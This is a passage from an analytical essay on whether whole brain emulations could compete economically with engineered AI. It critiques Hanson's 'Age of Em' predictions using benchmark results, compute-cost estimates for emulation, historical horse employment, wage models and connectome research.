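Some of AI's remaining weaknesses are where Hanson expected them. Epoch's models had most trouble with planning research and judging quality, both of which are on his list of interdependent tasks. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also found that agents struggle with such work. The study gave them questions from research papers that were not yet public, and the original researchers graded the answers. Its conclusions are tentative because the sample was small.

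Other results contradict Hanson's ordering. Interpreting, communicating and advising are on the same list, but language models could translate and write reports well before robots could do most repairs. Using computers is on his list of less interdependent work, yet the Center for AI Safety found in July that operating professional software was still among the weakest skills of AI agents. Agents also had trouble transcribing music and testing video games, which people can do with little coordination. They didn't do worse on projects that had taken professionals longer.

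Hanson could reply that repairs depend on many details of the physical world, which his definition counts as dependencies. But then his own list misplaces repairs. If people decide how interdependent a task is only after seeing whether AI can do it, the theory will fit any result, much like the explanations of the bluebirds' behaviour that Gould and Lewontin criticised. In a fairer test, people would rate each task's interdependence before seeing how often AI succeeds at it.

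The way developers train AI may explain the pattern better. Developers can automatically check whether a program works, so they can reward a model for millions of correct programs. They can't so easily check whether an experiment was worth doing. If models lack judgement in research because they get too little good feedback, rather than because their parts are badly connected, the weakness should shrink as developers find better ways to grade such work.

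The measured gaps are already shrinking fast. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in about 13 months, and the best average on Epoch's tasks rose from 65 to 82 per cent in under six weeks. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz 2026), a review of the new model, reports that the model's advantage over Claude Opus 5.5 appears mainly in long, difficult or complex tasks. Under Hanson's theory, we would expect progress on such tasks to slow, but so far it has not.

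These tests leave out long-term cooperation with other people, so it is harder to judge. A speaker on the economics podcast Justified Posteriors called this the "meeting problem". Much office work is getting people to agree and keeping them informed, and writing the report is only a small part. An emulation of an experienced manager would start with decades of practice at this. No published score measures how well an AI agent would run a department of 50 people for a year, so Hanson could still be right about the most interdependent jobs.

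Hanson's argument from legacy has weakened more. Language models learned from human writing, so they can already use the languages, documents and software that people made for one another. He also argues that the kind of mind that has recently done a task has an advantage in keeping it, especially if it also does the neighbouring tasks. He expected this to help emulations, which would take over from human workers. But firms are now reorganising their work around AI agents. If they continue for years before the first emulation is ready, AI agents will have this advantage instead, and employers will have to pay to fit emulations in.

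## What an hour of emulated work would cost

Even an emulation that ran a department better than any AI agent would have to earn enough to pay for its computers. Premise 5 of the case against emulated labour is that employers choose whichever system produces more for its cost. A 2026 estimate suggests that an hour of emulated work would cost far more than an hour of a human professional's time, and that the same computers could run more than a thousand copies of an AI model instead.

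### The hiring condition

Suppose that an employer rents compute at a price r per unit and can use it to run either an emulation or engineered AI on some task. In an hour, the emulation uses c_E units of compute and produces output worth q_E. The AI uses c_A units and produces output worth q_A. A dollar spent on compute then buys output worth q_E/(r × c_E) from the emulation, or q_A/(r × c_A) from the AI. The price r is the same for both, so it cancels, and the employer picks the emulation only if

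q_E/c_E > q_A/c_A

An emulation that drafts contracts worth twice as much as the AI's therefore loses the job if it needs three times the compute. If no AI can do the task, q_A is zero, and the emulation gets the job as long as its work is worth more than the compute it uses.

Cheaper chips help an emulation compete with people, but they do not change the condition, because they lower the AI's costs in the same proportion.

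### Why comparative advantage does not protect emulations

Economists often answer fears of automation with the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817. Suppose an AI can write 20 contracts or handle 20 client calls in an hour, while a human lawyer can write one contract or handle four calls. The AI is better at both. But if the lawyer takes four calls, the AI saves 12 minutes, enough to write four more contracts. An hour of the lawyer's time is therefore worth four contracts to the firm, although she could write only one herself.

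This works because the lawyer adds to what the firm can do without using any of its chips. If the firm replaced her with an emulation that had the same abilities and used as much compute per hour as the AI, it would have to switch off the AI for every hour it ran the emulation. It would handle four calls with compute that could have handled 20. If the firm had to run the emulation, it could use comparative advantage to decide which task to give it, but the principle gives no reason to run it.

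### The decline of working horses

Horses also lost their jobs to machines that competed for the same resources, though at first machines created more work for them. The number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833, after the railway opened. But the railway replaced horses at only one task and made their other tasks more valuable, because people and goods still had to get to and from the stations. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that horse employment in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

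Petrol engines could do the short journeys too. *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900* quotes the economist Gregory Clark, who writes that the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell to under two million by 1924. Clark writes that there was always a wage at which every horse could have stayed in work, but it was "so low that it did not pay for their feed".

The American decline was larger. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba 1959), a US Department of Agriculture report, reports almost 26 million horses and mules on farms in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958, a fall of 87 per cent. Tractors worked faster, and a 1943 study in the South found that using them instead of mules saved up to half of the operating cost per acre for some operations.

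Feed was expensive because growing it took land. American horses and mules consumed the crops from about 93 million acres at the peak in 1915, according to *Reshaping the Landscape*, a history of the tractor. As their numbers fell, feed became cheaper, which should have made the remaining horses easier to keep. But the price could fall only so far because farmers could use the land to grow food for people instead, which is probably why cheaper feed did not save the horses. Similarly, if companies stopped running emulations, chips would not become much cheaper as long as they could earn money by running AI on them.

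Horses lasted longest on small cotton and tobacco farms, whose owners could not afford a tractor and its implements. Even there they did little work. About two thirds of the farms that still used horses or mules in 1956 worked them fewer than ten days that year. Small firms would not have a similar reason to use emulations, because running even one would take thousands of chips, whereas a small firm can buy an AI model's output by the word.

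### Wages when compute can do any job

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens to wages in an economy where compute can do every kind of work. The amount of any type of work that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is the human labour spent on it, Q is the compute spent on it, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labour. Restrepo allows for jobs such as therapy, where people may value a human touch, by giving them a very high α.

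He separates "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, from "supplementary" work, such as hospitality. The economy cannot keep growing unless it gets more bottleneck work or the price of that work rises without limit. If people specialised in a bottleneck task, as comparative advantage might seem to recommend, the amount of that task would stay fixed while compute, and everything made with it, kept growing. Eventually it would pay to use compute for that task as well. From then on, a worker who can do the task earns

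W = A × α

where A is the value of what a unit of compute can produce elsewhere. The wage is what the worker saves the economy in compute. Wages do not fall to zero, and if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, total wages end up at least as high as before AI. But they stop growing with the economy, so labour's share of income tends towards zero.

Applied to emulations, the model is harsher. An emulation that does one unit of work earns A × α, like a person, but it also uses compute worth A × c, where c is the amount it needs for that unit. Its profit is

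A × (α − c)

If emulation is the cheapest way to replace a human worker, α equals c and the emulation breaks even. If engineered AI can do the work with less compute, α falls to the amount the AI needs, and the emulation loses money however much compute the economy has. A human worker can accept the lower wage and keep working. Restrepo also expects people to keep some supplementary work because compute has better uses, but that reason cannot apply to an emulation, which itself runs on compute.

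Hanson argued in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) that emulations are so similar to people that if they are much better at any job, they are probably better at almost all jobs. Machines that are very different from people are more likely to leave people many jobs. Engineered AI is very different from a brain, so by the same reasoning there may be jobs where an emulation's output is worth much more than an AI's. How much more it must be worth to justify using the emulation depends on how much compute each uses.

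### From synapses to 20,000 chips

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates the compute for an emulation by adding up the compute needed to simulate its parts. The author used Anthropic's AI model Claude extensively for the calculations and the writing, and Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed arithmetic.

The calculation starts from a brain model in Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. The model divides each neuron into five compartments and calculates the electric currents through each compartment's membrane. It also lets synapses briefly strengthen or weaken with use. The computer updates the whole model 10,000 times per second of simulated time.

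| Part of the brain | Number | Operations per second for each | Operations per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion | 3.45 million | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| Synapses | 170 trillion | 80,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |

Simulating synapses takes up 98 per cent of the computation. The post measures compute in H100-equivalents. The Nvidia H100, a data centre chip introduced in 2022, can do about 67 trillion operations per second of the kind this simulation needs, so the whole simulation would need roughly 200,000 H100s.

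Several corrections change that figure. Reading every synapse from memory 10,000 times a second would take so long that the emulation would need 400,000 to 1 million chips. The model also leaves out long-term learning, which would roughly double the calculations and the memory. However, neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so in more than 99.9 per cent of the updates, nothing would have happened at the synapse. Software that updates a synapse only when a signal arrives could speed up the whole simulation by 10 to 50 times. Storing numbers less precisely would double the speed again.

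After these savings, the main problem is memory capacity. The computer has to hold the state of every synapse, busy or idle, which takes 3 to 5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so 3.5 petabytes would fill about 44,000 of them. The post's central estimate of 20,000 chips assumes that the owner also deletes many of the weakest synapses, reducing the total to about 2 petabytes. The post's full range is 10,000 to 40,000 chips.

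At a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip, one emulation costs

20,000 × $2 = $40,000

an hour. The chips would have arithmetic capacity to spare, because the emulation needs so many of them for their memory. It could therefore run up to about five times as fast as a person for the same money, and an hour of its thought would cost between $8,000 and $40,000. That is 40 to 200 times the $200 an hour that the post allows for a senior professional.

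On these chips, an emulation's cost would not rise in proportion to its speed, although Hanson expected it to. An emulation running at half speed needs the same amount of memory for twice as long, so each hour of its thought costs twice as much unless the owner can use slower, cheaper memory. Running much faster than human speed is difficult because all the chips must finish each step before any can start the next. At ten times human speed, each step must finish within 10 microseconds, but computing the neurons' equations alone takes 11. At a thousand times human speed, a step would last 0.1 microseconds, and light travels only 30 metres in that time.

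Hanson's frequent archive copies would be expensive too. At the post's storage price of about $20 per terabyte per month, one complete 2-petabyte (2,000-terabyte) copy would cost about $40,000 a month. An owner who wanted an archive every five minutes would have to save only what had changed since the last one.

### What else the chips could do

The post estimates that a large AI model needs 8 to 16 H100s, so the chips for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 instances of the model. To meet the hiring condition, the emulation would have to produce more than all those instances together. If it ran at five times human speed, each hour of its thought would need to be worth 250 to 500 hours of one instance's work. If later models need 100 chips each, the same chips could run only 200 instances, and each hour of the emulation's thought would need to be worth 40 hours of one instance's work.

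An instance is not equivalent to a person, so these ratios do not measure how much less an emulation would produce. Counting each instance as one worker also favors the emulation, because companies usually have a single running model answer many users at once.

The gap is even larger for a finished piece of work. A 2,000-word memo takes about 3,000 tokens, which cost 3 to 9 cents at $10 to $30 per million. An emulation that spent four hours on the memo at human speed would cost $160,000. An AI agent may generate far more text than it delivers, because it searches for information and revises drafts. But even if it used a million tokens, the emulation's memo would cost more than 5,000 times as much.

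The world also has too few chips for Hanson's scenario. The post uses a forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2026. Together, these could run 2,000 emulations at five times human speed, enough to do the work of about 10,000 people.

### How reliable the estimate is

The memory and arithmetic figures match the report they came from. In a summary of their results, Zanichelli and colleagues give 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10¹⁹ operations a second for a human brain. That much memory would fill 12,500 to 37,500 H100s, close to the post's range of chip counts.

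The report and the LessWrong post differ about how well chips would run an emulation. The report compares the computing power required with that of the Colossus cluster, whose 100,000 H100s could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. At that rate, 14,000 chips would be enough for the arithmetic in the table. But an H100 reaches its top speed only when it multiplies large blocks of numbers, and the LessWrong post argues that the scattered updates of a brain simulation cannot use the circuits that do this. The report also warns that theoretical peak speeds leave out delays in moving data.

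Actual simulations have been much slower than the estimate assumes. The largest one mentioned in the post had 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips and ran at 1/120 of human speed. An hour of brain activity therefore took

14,000 × 120 = 1,680,000

chip-hours, or 84 times the 20,000 in the estimate. Those chips were not H100s, and the software could surely improve. But the estimate assumes a more detailed brain as well as a large gain in efficiency, and the post admits that nobody has measured how well the event-based method works across thousands of chips.

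The largest uncertainty is how much biological detail an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave a range of computing requirements from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second. The five-compartment model is near the bottom of that range. It leaves out the chemicals that adjust entire brain regions, and the glia, cells that support neurons and may affect their signals. Some neurons might also need hundreds of compartments. But Michael Andregg suggested in *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation* (2023) that an emulation may need less computing power than people assume, especially if simulating the brain's circuits is enough.

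The rental price will also change before anyone can run an emulation. According to the report, the fastest supercomputer in 2024 had about 540 times as much memory as the fastest in 2004. If memory per dollar improved at the same rate, the price of an hour of emulated thought would fall to $200 in 12 to 17 years. This estimate is rough because the two machines did not cost the same. The lower price would make emulations affordable compared with people, but would not help them compete with AI models on the same chips.

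### Why a 20-watt brain is so expensive to imitate

A brain uses about 20 watts. An H100 can use about 700, so 20,000 of them need up to 14 megawatts, or 700,000 times as much as a brain. The computer in this case is calculating what each part of a brain would do, which is much harder than thinking, so this ratio does not mean that brains think 700,000 times as efficiently as computers. Similarly, a computer can add two numbers in a billionth of a second, but would take far longer to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same sum.

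The brain's parts also differ greatly from a chip's. Neurons are slow, so the brain gets its computing power from trillions of synapses working at the same time. Each synapse stores its own strength and uses it in place. A chip has fewer, much faster circuits and stores most of its data away from them, so to emulate a synapse it has to fetch the synapse's strength, use it and write back the result.

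Moving data has become the slow part of computing. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, the peak speed of arithmetic has tripled, while the speed of reading memory has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the speed of links between chips by 1.4. Over 20 years, those rates compound to factors of about 59,000 for arithmetic, 110 for memory and 29 for links. An emulation most needs fast data movement, which has improved far less than arithmetic. Engineers can design AI to do a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches, but an emulation has to keep the brain's wiring.

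This is an evolutionary constraint, and also a mismatch in Lloyd and colleagues' sense. Natural selection was limited to living cells, and dense connections between slow cells work well in a skull but become a disadvantage when copied onto a chip.

It is a much larger handicap than tiredness. The $8,000 to $40,000 in the estimate applies only if the emulation works every hour it runs. Sleep and leisure raise the cost of an hour's work as follows.

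| Working pattern | Cost at human speed | Cost at five times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh copy for each short task | $40,000 | $8,000 |
| 12 hours' work in every 24 | $80,000 | $16,000 |
| 8 hours' work in every 24 | $120,000 | $24,000 |

Short-lived copies cut the cost by a factor of two or three, as Hanson expected. But even in the cheapest case, an emulation that never tired would cost 40 times as much as a human professional working normal hours. On these figures, the way the brain computes would cost an employer far more than boredom or the need for sleep.

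### Simpler neurons and brain-like chips

Simulating each neuron in less detail would lower the cost. The simplest common model treats a neuron as a leaky container of charge that fires when it is full. It needs 4,000 to 40,000 operations per second of simulated time, compared with 3.45 million for the five-compartment version. *The case for emulating insect brains* (2018) describes models this simple as almost certainly too crude to be realistic.

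Even if simpler neuron models were good enough, they would hardly reduce the number of chips, because synapses take up most of the memory. At the LessWrong post's estimate of about 100 bits per synapse, 170 trillion synapses would take about 2 petabytes, enough to fill some 27,000 H100s with the wiring diagram alone. Simpler neurons would let the emulation run faster on the same chips, which would lower the cost of each hour of thought. But even at 100 times human speed, an hour of thought would cost $400. The emulation could not reach that speed, because a step would last only about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return, which leaves no time for calculation.

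Chips designed to resemble brains could save more. They put memory beside the circuits that use it and do work only when a signal arrives. Intel's Hala Point system, at Sandia National Laboratories, has more than 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses. Matching a human brain would take about 75 such systems for the neurons, but more than 1,300 for the synapses. The detailed neuron equations are also hard to run on this hardware, because their variables change continuously and not only when signals arrive.

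If brain-like chips became cheap, emulations and AI models would no longer rent the same machines, but they would still compete for factory capacity and electricity. A factory that makes brain-like chips could make AI chips instead, and both kinds need power. The hiring condition would therefore still apply, and an emulation would have to produce more than engineered AI for each unit of factory capacity and power.

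### Training a smaller network to imitate the emulation

The largest possible saving comes from not simulating individual cells. The LessWrong post cites a 2020 report by Joe Carlsmith, whose central estimate was that 10¹⁵ operations a second could match the brain's performance at its tasks. About 15 H100s doing ordinary arithmetic would reach that rate, at a total cost of $30 an hour. That is less than a professional costs, and a large AI model uses about the same number of chips.

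Carlsmith's estimate is about what a computer could achieve with the right software, which may be very hard to write. It does not show that 15 chips could run an emulation of a particular person's brain. It also counts operations but not memory, and the detailed emulation is so large because of the memory it needs.

One way to look for that software is distillation, which means training a smaller network to imitate a larger system. A company would run the full emulation, record what it did in many situations, and adjust the smaller network until it did the same. If the network could learn only from the emulation's behaviour, the recordings would contain very little information. At Zheng and Meister's 10 bits per second, a year of 16-hour days gives

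10 × 21,000,000 = 210,000,000 bits

or about 26 megabytes. Running the emulation for that year, including its sleep, would cost $70 million even at the lower price of $8,000 per hour of experience. The smaller network could start from a language model that already knew most of what people know, so that it had to learn only what was distinctive about this person. But then the company could record the living person at work for an ordinary salary, and would hardly need the emulation.

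The signals inside the emulated brain contain far more information. If the brain divides cleanly into regions, the company could train a small replacement for each region from its inputs and outputs. Hanson and Smigrodzki could not settle whether the brain is modular enough for this. According to the LessWrong post, distillation should work fairly well for a person's next few seconds of behaviour. It is much less certain to work for how someone's beliefs and memories develop over months, which matters for an emulation managing a long project.

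The post also argues that a distilled emulation would inherit the brain's inefficiencies. It probably would not inherit the brain's computational inefficiency, because the smaller network has to give the same answers without going through the same steps. It is more likely to inherit inefficient behaviour, since a network that imitated an easily distracted lawyer would be easily distracted too. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, the distilled network would no longer be an emulation, because its internal steps would differ from the brain's. It would be engineered AI trained to act like one person, and employers would choose it only if it did better than networks of the same size that had learned from millions of people and from automatic tests of their own work.

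## Circumstances in which emulations would still be hired

Whether an employer would hire an emulation depends on how it compares with the engineered AI that the employer could run on the same chips. Without such AI, emulations would compete only with living workers, which is the case Hanson had in mind. That case could still arise if governments stopped AI development. Even if capable AI were available, a few buyers might want something that only a scanned human brain can provide.

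### Which technology would come first

Hanson expected emulations in roughly a century. AI researchers had told him that AI was covering 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human ability every twenty years. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, and AI would cover another 25 to 50 per cent of it before emulations arrived. This fits his assumption that AI would be less than halfway there by then.

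At Slate Star Codex, Alexander complained that Hanson held forecasts of AI and emulation to different standards. Hanson had set aside the published surveys about AI, yet took his date for emulation from hopeful articles by a few futurists and, as far as Alexander could tell, had not asked a single neuroscientist. Alexander also expected AI research to speed up as investment grew. Hanson argues in his book that progress usually grows much less than proportionately with funding, but the study he cites is about government spending on farm research and crop productivity.

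Hanson's conclusion depends heavily on a steady pace. Suppose instead that progress doubles in each twenty-year period, starting at 5 per cent. After n periods, AI has covered

5 × (2ⁿ − 1) per cent

of the distance. It reaches 100 per cent after 4.4 periods, or 88 years. If the first period brings 10 per cent, it takes 69 years. In both cases AI arrives before Hanson's emulations.

Hanson nevertheless became more confident. In the book, he expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30 per cent of future situations if his assumptions held, and in at least 5 per cent regardless. (Alexander quotes the second figure as 10.) In a later blog post, he gave the book an 80 per cent chance of proving a useful guide and offered to bet on it at even odds. He pointed to the variety of mental work and argued that one team was very unlikely to invent an AI that could do nearly everything.

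Hanson predicted that emulated work would earn more than some share of world income within some number of economic doublings after emulations became as cheap as the median human worker. The bet is hard to settle because he specified neither the share nor the number of doublings, and the count of doublings has not started, since no human emulation exists.

Hanson was right that no single team would take over, since several companies now sell comparable AI models. But he expected AI to gain broad abilities through the slow accumulation of many separate tools, whereas these models are all much the same kind of system and learned to write, translate and program within a few years. His assumption about timing has held up less well, because engineered AI already completes about two fifths of the freelance projects in one demanding test and probably has decades left to improve before anyone can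 emulate a human.

### Worms, flies and mice

Researchers have complete wiring maps, or connectomes, only for very small nervous systems. They have mapped about ten *C. elegans* roundworms, each with some 300 neurons, and published a map of a female fruit fly's whole brain in 2024. Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced a map of a male fly's central nervous system in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is*. It contains over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. The map includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, so researchers can use it to connect a simulated brain to a simulated body.

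Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the largest detailed map covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, or about 0.2 per cent of the mouse brain. The largest human sample is the same size, which is less than a millionth of a human brain, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

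Some models built from these maps reproduce simple behaviour. Worm models can crawl. For the fly, Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same settings in 2024 and calculated the strength of each connection as

w = k × s × n

where n is the number of synapses between the two neurons, s is +1 if they excite and −1 if they inhibit, and k is a single constant for the whole brain, which the team found by trial and error. Simulated sugar on the taste neurons then produced activity reasonably close to recordings from feeding flies. But most of the virtual brain stayed silent, as Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), and the model could not fly, learn or sing.

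The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* describes a March 2026 model from the company Eon Systems, with over 125,000 neurons connected to a virtual fly body. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, then seemed to confirm online that the company had uploaded a fly. Carboncopies, a foundation concerned with brain emulation, responded by asking for agreed definitions and tests of success.

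An experiment published two weeks after Eon's announcement shows why such tests matter. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that researchers used a network based on a worm's connectome to control a digital fly's body. If training can make a worm's wiring move a virtual fly, then a walking virtual fly is weak evidence that its modellers have reproduced a fly's brain.

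The same problem affected the demonstrations that followed the release of the male map. In one, a virtual fly appeared to play the video game Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) reports that the fly's maker had trained it on a single piece of music and that it hardly used its visual input, and concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly.

The science journalist 许 (2026) reports in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* that in November 2026, researchers from the Janelia campus in Virginia presented a more carefully built digital fly, in which they had linked each of 96 leg muscles to the neurons that contract it. When they prompted the fly to turn, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity like that in a living fly.

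### From a wiring map to a brain that learns

A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is or how long its signal takes. Recordings of living brains could help supply the missing values, but nobody has yet recorded every neuron of any animal at once. The best recordings of the worm cover about half its neurons for a few minutes. In mice, researchers can measure a million neurons about 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Schons estimates that a human brain would need 86 billion neurons measured 200 times a second, or 860,000 times as many measurements.

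Even a model with all the right values might not learn. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* sets a minimum standard for emulation that requires synapses to change with experience and connections to grow and disappear, but most current models keep their connections fixed. According to the LessWrong post on emulation costs, a human brain model with fixed connections would behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. An employer could not use it even for the one-hour tasks that Hanson gives to short-lived copies, because it could not remember its instructions.

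The rules of learning are hard to discover because scientists would have to watch the same synapses for hours or days, and imaging at that resolution destroys the tissue. In the closest project so far, researchers recorded about 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish as it behaved, then scanned the same brain. This can show how wiring relates to activity, but not how the wiring changes, because the brain was scanned only once.

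Another approach is to train a network on brain recordings. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to do this with five years of new data, and reports doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. Such a network might predict brain activity well without reproducing the brain's internal workings, which would make it a simulation rather than an emulation by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition.

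### When a human emulation might be possible

Schons, who led the 2025 report, expects a good emulation of a fly-sized brain within three to eight years and a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about $1 billion. He suggests the late 2040s for the first human emulation, costing tens of billions of dollars. He calls these dates optimistic and says the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also gives "a few decades".

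AI could make emulation arrive sooner. Schons doubts it would help much, because software can't eliminate the time needed to prepare and scan tissue. The LessWrong author thinks a superintelligent AI might need only about a year. But superintelligent AI would already exist by then, so employers would have even less use for an emulation.

Schons also expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. A generic emulation would not have any person's memories. It could not provide the workers for Hanson's economy, which depends on copying the thousand or so most productive people, and it would not suit a buyer who wanted a particular person.

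### A lasting halt to AI development

If governments permanently stopped AI development, emulations might be the only way to produce skilled workers faster than people can raise and educate them. Demand for emulations could then be enormous, and it would grow as chips became cheaper. Most of Hanson's reasoning about wages and copying would apply again.

Even if AI development were halted, emulations would still have to compete with the models available when the halt began, and models already write software and translate. Governments would have to ban the use of those models as well to give emulations the whole market.

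Even if using AI were banned, emulations would still have to compete with living workers. The ban would make chips much cheaper, since their main buyers would disappear, but an emulation would still need electricity. With 20,000 of today's chips, it could use 14,000 kilowatt-hours every hour. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $980, or about $200 for each hour of thought if the emulation runs at five times human speed. Even with free chips, an emulation would therefore cost about as much as the professional it replaced, and it would need better hardware to be cheaper.

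The halt would also have to last. If it has a probability h of collapsing in any year, the chance that it survives N years is

(1 − h)ᴺ

If a human emulation is 25 years away, a halt with a 2 per cent risk of collapse each year has a 60 per cent chance of lasting that long. The chance falls to 28 per cent if the yearly risk is 5 per cent, and to 7 per cent if it is 10 per cent.

A government that wanted to stop AI might well stop emulation too. In the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon points out that faster hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience help people build brain-like AI as well as emulations. Emulated researchers could also design new AI faster than living researchers could. Salamon therefore regards a world of emulations as unstable, because it would lead either to engineered AI or to an end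 of research.

The LessWrong author puts the chance of a worldwide halt in which emulations would be useful for safety at about 1 per cent, as a rough guess. This estimate doesn't cover ordinary jobs, but a halt that is strict enough to remove the competition, lasts for decades and still permits emulation seems unlikely.

### Work that needs one person's memory or judgement

Some work depends on what one person knows. A company might want its late founder's advice, or a laboratory might need the only scientist who remembers why an experiment was set up as it was. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* compares an emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary does not mention, the model would probably invent an answer, while an emulation would remember the event or know that it did not remember.

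While a person is alive, an employer can consult them directly. Scanning would destroy the person's brain, so the employer would be replacing a worker who costs perhaps $200 an hour with an emulation that costs at least $8,000 an hour. An emulation makes more sense when the person is dying, or when their judgement is valuable enough to be needed in many places at once.

The scan adds a large fixed cost. Suppose that it costs $1 billion, which would require the price of mapping a neuron to fall to about a cent, and that the person's advice is worth $10,000 an hour. At $8,000 an hour for hardware, each hour leaves $2,000 towards the scan, which takes

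1,000,000,000 / 2,000 = 500,000 hours

of advice to pay for. One emulation running at five times human speed would need more than 11 years without sleep or leisure. Copies could share the work, if enough people wanted the advice at that price. At $10 billion, nearer to what Schons expects with present technology, the emulations would have to sell ten times as much.

Buyers would also need to trust the copy. The LessWrong author notes that people can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak, but drugs and small genetic differences noticeably alter learning and mood. A small error in the copy's learning rules could therefore make its decisions drift from the founder's. The founder's knowledge would also go out of date. Old memories would keep their value longest in cases such as historical testimony or a disputed agreement, which need only a few hours of work.

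### Buyers who want a human

People may want a human therapist, priest or judge even if an AI gives equally good answers, a preference that Restrepo's model allows. An emulation might benefit from the same preference because it would have human memories and feelings. Unlike a living therapist, it could also see thousands of clients at once.

But living people can also meet the demand for human contact, and they are more certain to count as human. A client who dislikes confiding in a computer may dislike confiding in an emulation too, even though it came from a brain scan. Buyers can also lose interest in human contact when a machine is cheaper. One of Hanson's readers pointed out that bank clerks used to have social relationships with their customers, and cash machines do not.

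No living person can compete with an emulation when the buyer wants a particular human who has died. A widow might pay to talk to her husband, or an audience might pay to hear a dead singer perform new songs. A cheap AI imitation would satisfy some of these buyers, especially the audience. But the widow might care whether her husband was really there, and a better imitation would not resolve that.

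Some people might also pay to be emulated, in the hope of living longer. The hiring condition doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that an employer runs an emulation only for its work. If the emulation's owner has already paid for the chips, its work has no extra hardware cost, and it can accept any wage it prefers to free time. It could then find work through comparative advantage, as living people do. But 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each cost $350 million a year. At an annual return of 3.5 per cent, a person would need $10 billion to cover that from investment income, and someone that rich would have little reason to look for a job.

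### Roles for a mind with familiar motives

Employers might prefer emulations for some jobs because of their evolved motives. Salamon calls emulations "a relatively known quantity" compared with AI, because they would share human values. People have long experience of judging one another's honesty and designing institutions that limit the damage when they misjudge it. An AI company might therefore want emulations of trusted people to supervise its models or do safety research. Salamon adds that an employer could test an emulation repeatedly from the same saved state, then give it a limited role.

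Testing would be a real advantage over hiring a living person. If an emulation resists temptation in all of n independent tests, its true failure rate is probably below

3/n

with 95 per cent confidence. After 1,000 clean tests, the rate is probably below 0.3 per cent, although that still allows 30 failures in 10,000 real temptations. The tests would also have to resemble the job closely, and the emulation must not be able to tell which situations are tests.

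Developers can test engineered AI in the same way. The LessWrong author doubts that an emulation would be more trustworthy, because researchers can see far more of what happens inside a language model and will have spent much more effort training and testing it. The careers charity 80,000 Hours suggests in its profile *Whole brain emulation* that emulations could be easier to understand than other AI, but warns that human motives might not survive in a digital environment and that people can be selfish and cruel. The confinement studies give some support to the first warning, since even carefully chosen crews show signs of strain. Knowing how ordinary people behave may be a poor guide to how a person would behave as software that could be copied or deleted.

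Salamon also argues that emulations could provide more time to design safety measures. If the leading country were four years ahead and its emulations ran a thousand times faster than people, they would have 4,000 years of thinking time. On the chips in the cost estimate, however, they could run only about five times faster, which gives 20 years. A larger team of living researchers could do more thinking at a small fraction of the price, but could not finish a long chain of reasoning as quickly.

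An emulation would be the best choice for a role of this kind only if its employer distrusted AI but could not find enough trustworthy living people. That might happen in a secret project, where every extra person is a risk and copies of one tested person would be safer. Such a project might need dozens of emulations, but probably not millions.

### How many emulations buyers could support

If buyers with special reasons to want emulations rented 1 per cent of the world's AI chips in 2026, they could run about 20 emulations, which would do the work of perhaps 100 people. Cheaper hardware would let them run more, but it would also lower the price of AI and of imitations of the dead.

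Hanson wrote that his book would still be fairly relevant if emulations earned only 10 per cent of world income. World income is roughly $120 trillion a year, so their share would be $12 trillion, enough to pay for about 34,000 emulations at $350 million each. These would need nearly 700 million chips, 17 times the number forecast for the end of 2026. Even at five times human speed, they would do the work of only about 170,000 people. Nobody would spend a tenth of the world's income on that, so emulations would first have to become much cheaper. Employers would also need a reason not to run AI on the same hardware, and of the cases considered here, only a lasting halt would give most employers such a reason.
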